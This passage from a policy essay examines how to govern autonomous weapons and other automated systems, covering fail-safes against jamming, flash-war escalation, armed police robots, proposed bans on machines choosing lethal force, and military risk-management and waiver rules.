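A civilian operator can usually reach its system to switch it off. But an enemy will try to jam a weapon's radio link, so the command to stop may never arrive. The weapon therefore needs its own limits on time and area, and a safe action to take when it reaches them. For example, a drone that runs out of time over a town must not fall with its explosives armed.

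Civilian and military rules also conflict over who should be able to shut a system down. Civilian rules expect a supplier to correct or withdraw a dangerous system. The White House memorandum requires that no company can disable or degrade a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military reason is sound, since an army cannot fight with equipment that a supplier may turn off. But if a supplier discovers a serious fault, only the customer can decide to stop using the system.

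Responsibility is clearest for the state, which international law holds accountable for violations by its forces. A war crimes conviction generally requires proof of intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness, so a programmer could rarely be convicted for ordinary carelessness. Victims also have little chance of compensation in court. American law, for example, bars claims against the government for harm from its forces' combat activities in wartime. Most civilians who lose a house to a weapon have weaker legal remedies than the customer with the frozen account.

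Secrecy makes every other safeguard harder to judge. DefenseScoop describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the reviews in its directive. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because an enemy who knew how a weapon recognises targets could fool it. Congress has partly addressed the problem by requiring disclosures that let legislators ask questions even when the public cannot. According to the Congressional Research Service, it must receive annual reports on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, as well as notice of any waiver and of changes to the directive.

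A banking regulator can demand a bank's logs, but the weapons convention has no inspectors. Inspection would be difficult even if it had them, because the difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely operated one may be a line of code that the owner can change after the inspection.

### From flash crash to "flash war"

The defence analyst Paul Scharre has used the Flash Crash to describe a military danger he calls a "flash war". Two countries' autonomous systems could react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before any leader has decided on it. Even if each country had tested its own weapons thoroughly, it could not have tested them against the other's secret software.

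Suppose two countries post armed drones along a disputed border. Each programs its drones to answer any attack with 20% more shots than they received, which its generals regard as a measured way to deter aggression. A sensor fault makes one side fire ten shots. If each reply takes two seconds, the twentieth reply comes after 40 seconds and consists of about 380 shots. If both sides had programmed their drones to reply with 20% fewer shots, the tenth reply would have been about one shot. Neither side can find the danger by examining only its own rule, because the outcome depends on both rules.

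The comparison with markets works well for interactions between systems, because programs in the Flash Crash also reacted to activity that other programs had caused. It is weaker on speed. Traders exchange messages in millionths of a second, but ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to reach each other, which leaves people time to intervene. The closest military equivalent of high-frequency trading is probably conflict between computer networks, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover autonomous systems in cyberspace.

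Financial markets have ways to recover from failures that enemies in a conflict lack. Exchanges could pause trading during the Flash Crash and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but no authority over both enemies could impose a pause, and deaths cannot be reversed. Each side can limit its own weapons, but may fear that if it stops firing first, the other will continue. Peacetime agreements could help, such as a direct line between commanders or a shared rule that unmanned systems never fire first.

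There is little evidence for the risk of a flash war. A RAND wargame published in 2020 suggested that widespread use of autonomous systems could lead to unintended escalation, but it was a single exercise with imagined forces. The most serious version of the risk would involve nuclear weapons. A Senate bill would forbid the American military to let AI decide whether to use them, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This prohibition seems well worthwhile, because a false alarm can be convincing and a mistaken launch would do far more harm than a slower human decision.

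### Armed police robots

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached explosives to a bomb disposal robot, steered it close to him and detonated the explosives. It was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot. Officers controlled the robot throughout, so it was not an autonomous weapon.

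California law requires local approval for military-style police equipment, so San Francisco's elected supervisors considered in advance whether police could use robots carrying explosives. On 29 November 2022 they voted to allow it as a last resort when lives were at risk. A week later, after protests, they prohibited this use for the time being.

Companies have set their own limits. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. The promise is voluntary and does little to prevent improvised weapons like the one in Dallas. In June 2022, Axon proposed drones with Taser stun guns to stop school shootings, then paused the project as most of its ethics board resigned. A 2015 North Dakota law banned lethal weapons on police drones but not less lethal ones.

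Neither the rules for military weapons nor the EU's AI Act clearly covers police robots that can use force. Humanitarian law governs armed conflict rather than ordinary policing, Article 36 reviews concern weapons of war, and the Pentagon's directive applies to the armed forces. The AI Act does cover police, but its list of high-risk police uses does not mention physical force, and a remote-controlled robot may contain no AI. An autonomous robot would probably come under the Act's strict rules only if it also did something on the list, such as matching faces.

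The general law on police force still applies. International standards allow police to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. That test is harder to apply when an officer operates a robot from behind a wall. He is in less danger than an officer facing a gunman, so he has more time to negotiate and a weaker claim of self-defence. But a gunman who keeps shooting may still threaten bystanders, and officers sent in to stop him could be killed. A Dallas grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

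Dallas officials improvised a new weapon during a crisis, without any earlier public decision about whether to allow it. San Francisco's method is better, even for people who disagree with its final vote, because the supervisors had to state the conditions in public before anyone used the robot. Other cities could require the same approval, along with a safety test and a ban on any robot that selects its own human targets.

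### Banning delegated force

One position is that machines should be prohibited from deciding to use lethal force, while the risks of other systems should be managed. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. He compared this with a trial, which requires a human judge even if a computer could predict the verdict. Wallach, who had earlier written about building moral decision-making into machines, also called for an international principle against machines making life-and-death decisions. For emerging technologies in general, he and the lawyer Gary Marchant favoured committees to coordinate regulators, companies and researchers.

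The American government argues instead that automated target recognition can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. If that were true, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Asaro's argument does not depend on error rates, so better accuracy would not refute it. The disagreement is about whether people have a right to a human decision that outweighs some number of lives saved. No public data show how many lives automated targeting would save, or whether it would save any on balance.

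A ban that followed the ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects would spare defensive systems. It would restrict targeting software much less when a person approves the software's suggestions. US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their operation against Iran in early 2026, and AI-assisted systems contributed to that pace, according to Homeland Security News Wire. That averages one target every 86 seconds, though many teams presumably worked in parallel, so each decision may have taken much longer. Even so, a human approval can be legal and still be as hasty as a bank reviewer's. A ban therefore needs a second rule on how people check targets and how well they do it.

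Jamming also gives both sides in a war a reason to remove the link between a weapon and its human operator. Homeland Security News Wire cites a claim in June 2026 that ten Ukrainian drones lost contact with their operators and then found and attacked Russian soldiers on their own. In July, a Russian drone with no visible antenna killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Experts cited by IBTimes UK nevertheless saw no evidence in November that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The missing antenna suggests that nobody steered the drone at the end, but someone may have chosen its target before launch. An effective ban would have to specify whether a weapon counts as autonomous when nobody steers it at the end, or only when nobody has chosen its target.

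### Bringing risk management to weapons

Others would apply civilian safety methods to weapons, including thorough testing, monitoring and incident reports. The American directive already contains much of this. A Senate draft described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* would go further by defining human judgement through specific features. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, which would need fail-safes and records of how it selected targets. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS. The targeting records would make the tracing condition much easier to check.

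The Pentagon's record of following its existing guidelines gives some idea of how this would work. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials thought their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once troops were using it. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, the three answers about monitoring are a bad sign, because monitoring should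 catch drift once a system is in use.

Risk management also requires someone to decide what error rate is acceptable. A bank can compare the cost of a missed fraud with that of a wrongly frozen account. Military planners already make similar comparisons, because humanitarian law accepts some unintended civilian deaths if they are not excessive, but the law never permits an attack on a person known to be a civilian. A test result such as "two misidentified people in every hundred" can help a commander decide where a weapon is too dangerous to use, but it does not address Asaro's objection that no machine should make the choice to attack.

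Better testing and reporting would still save lives under either view. The Patriot's victims were allies, and every army wants to avoid shooting down its own side's aircraft. Risk management is most likely to succeed when the military and the victims share an interest in this way. The department that buys, tests and uses the weapon has less reason to look for its mistakes when the victims are foreign civilians.

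### Bringing prohibitions to civilian uses

The weapons debate could also lead legislators to ban more civilian uses, as the AI Act does for some police systems. A ban makes most sense when the objection would remain even if the software were perfectly accurate, or when a mistake would be irreversible and nobody could safely test the system beforehand. A police robot that chose whom to shoot meets both conditions. Predicting crime from someone's personality alone meets the first, because it treats a person as a suspect without evidence of an act.

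The other running examples do not meet the conditions for a ban. An accurate credit model is useful to lenders and borrowers, and a lender can correct a wrong refusal. Banning trading algorithms would make trading more expensive, and order limits can contain the losses a ban would be meant to prevent. Telecoms operators could not run a modern network without automatic control. In a social media feed, the harm may come from a long sequence of videos that are each legal, so there would be no single act to ban. Legislators could ban a design feature such as autoplay for children, but they would still need measurements to find out whether companies had replaced it with something equally effective.

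A ban can also be worded so narrowly that it prohibits very little. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures or denials of benefits. An officer who glances at an AI match before making an arrest might comply with that rule. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department has since revised its directive so that its chief AI officer can grant waivers even for prohibited uses, as long as other laws and policies allow it. The chief AI officer must consult others and document the reasons.

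Some power to make exceptions is reasonable, because legislators cannot foresee every emergency. But an official inside the agency that wants the exception should not make the final decision. American law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the review of an autonomous weapon. A similar law could require a police or border agency to notify its legislature, and preferably the public, whenever it waives a ban.
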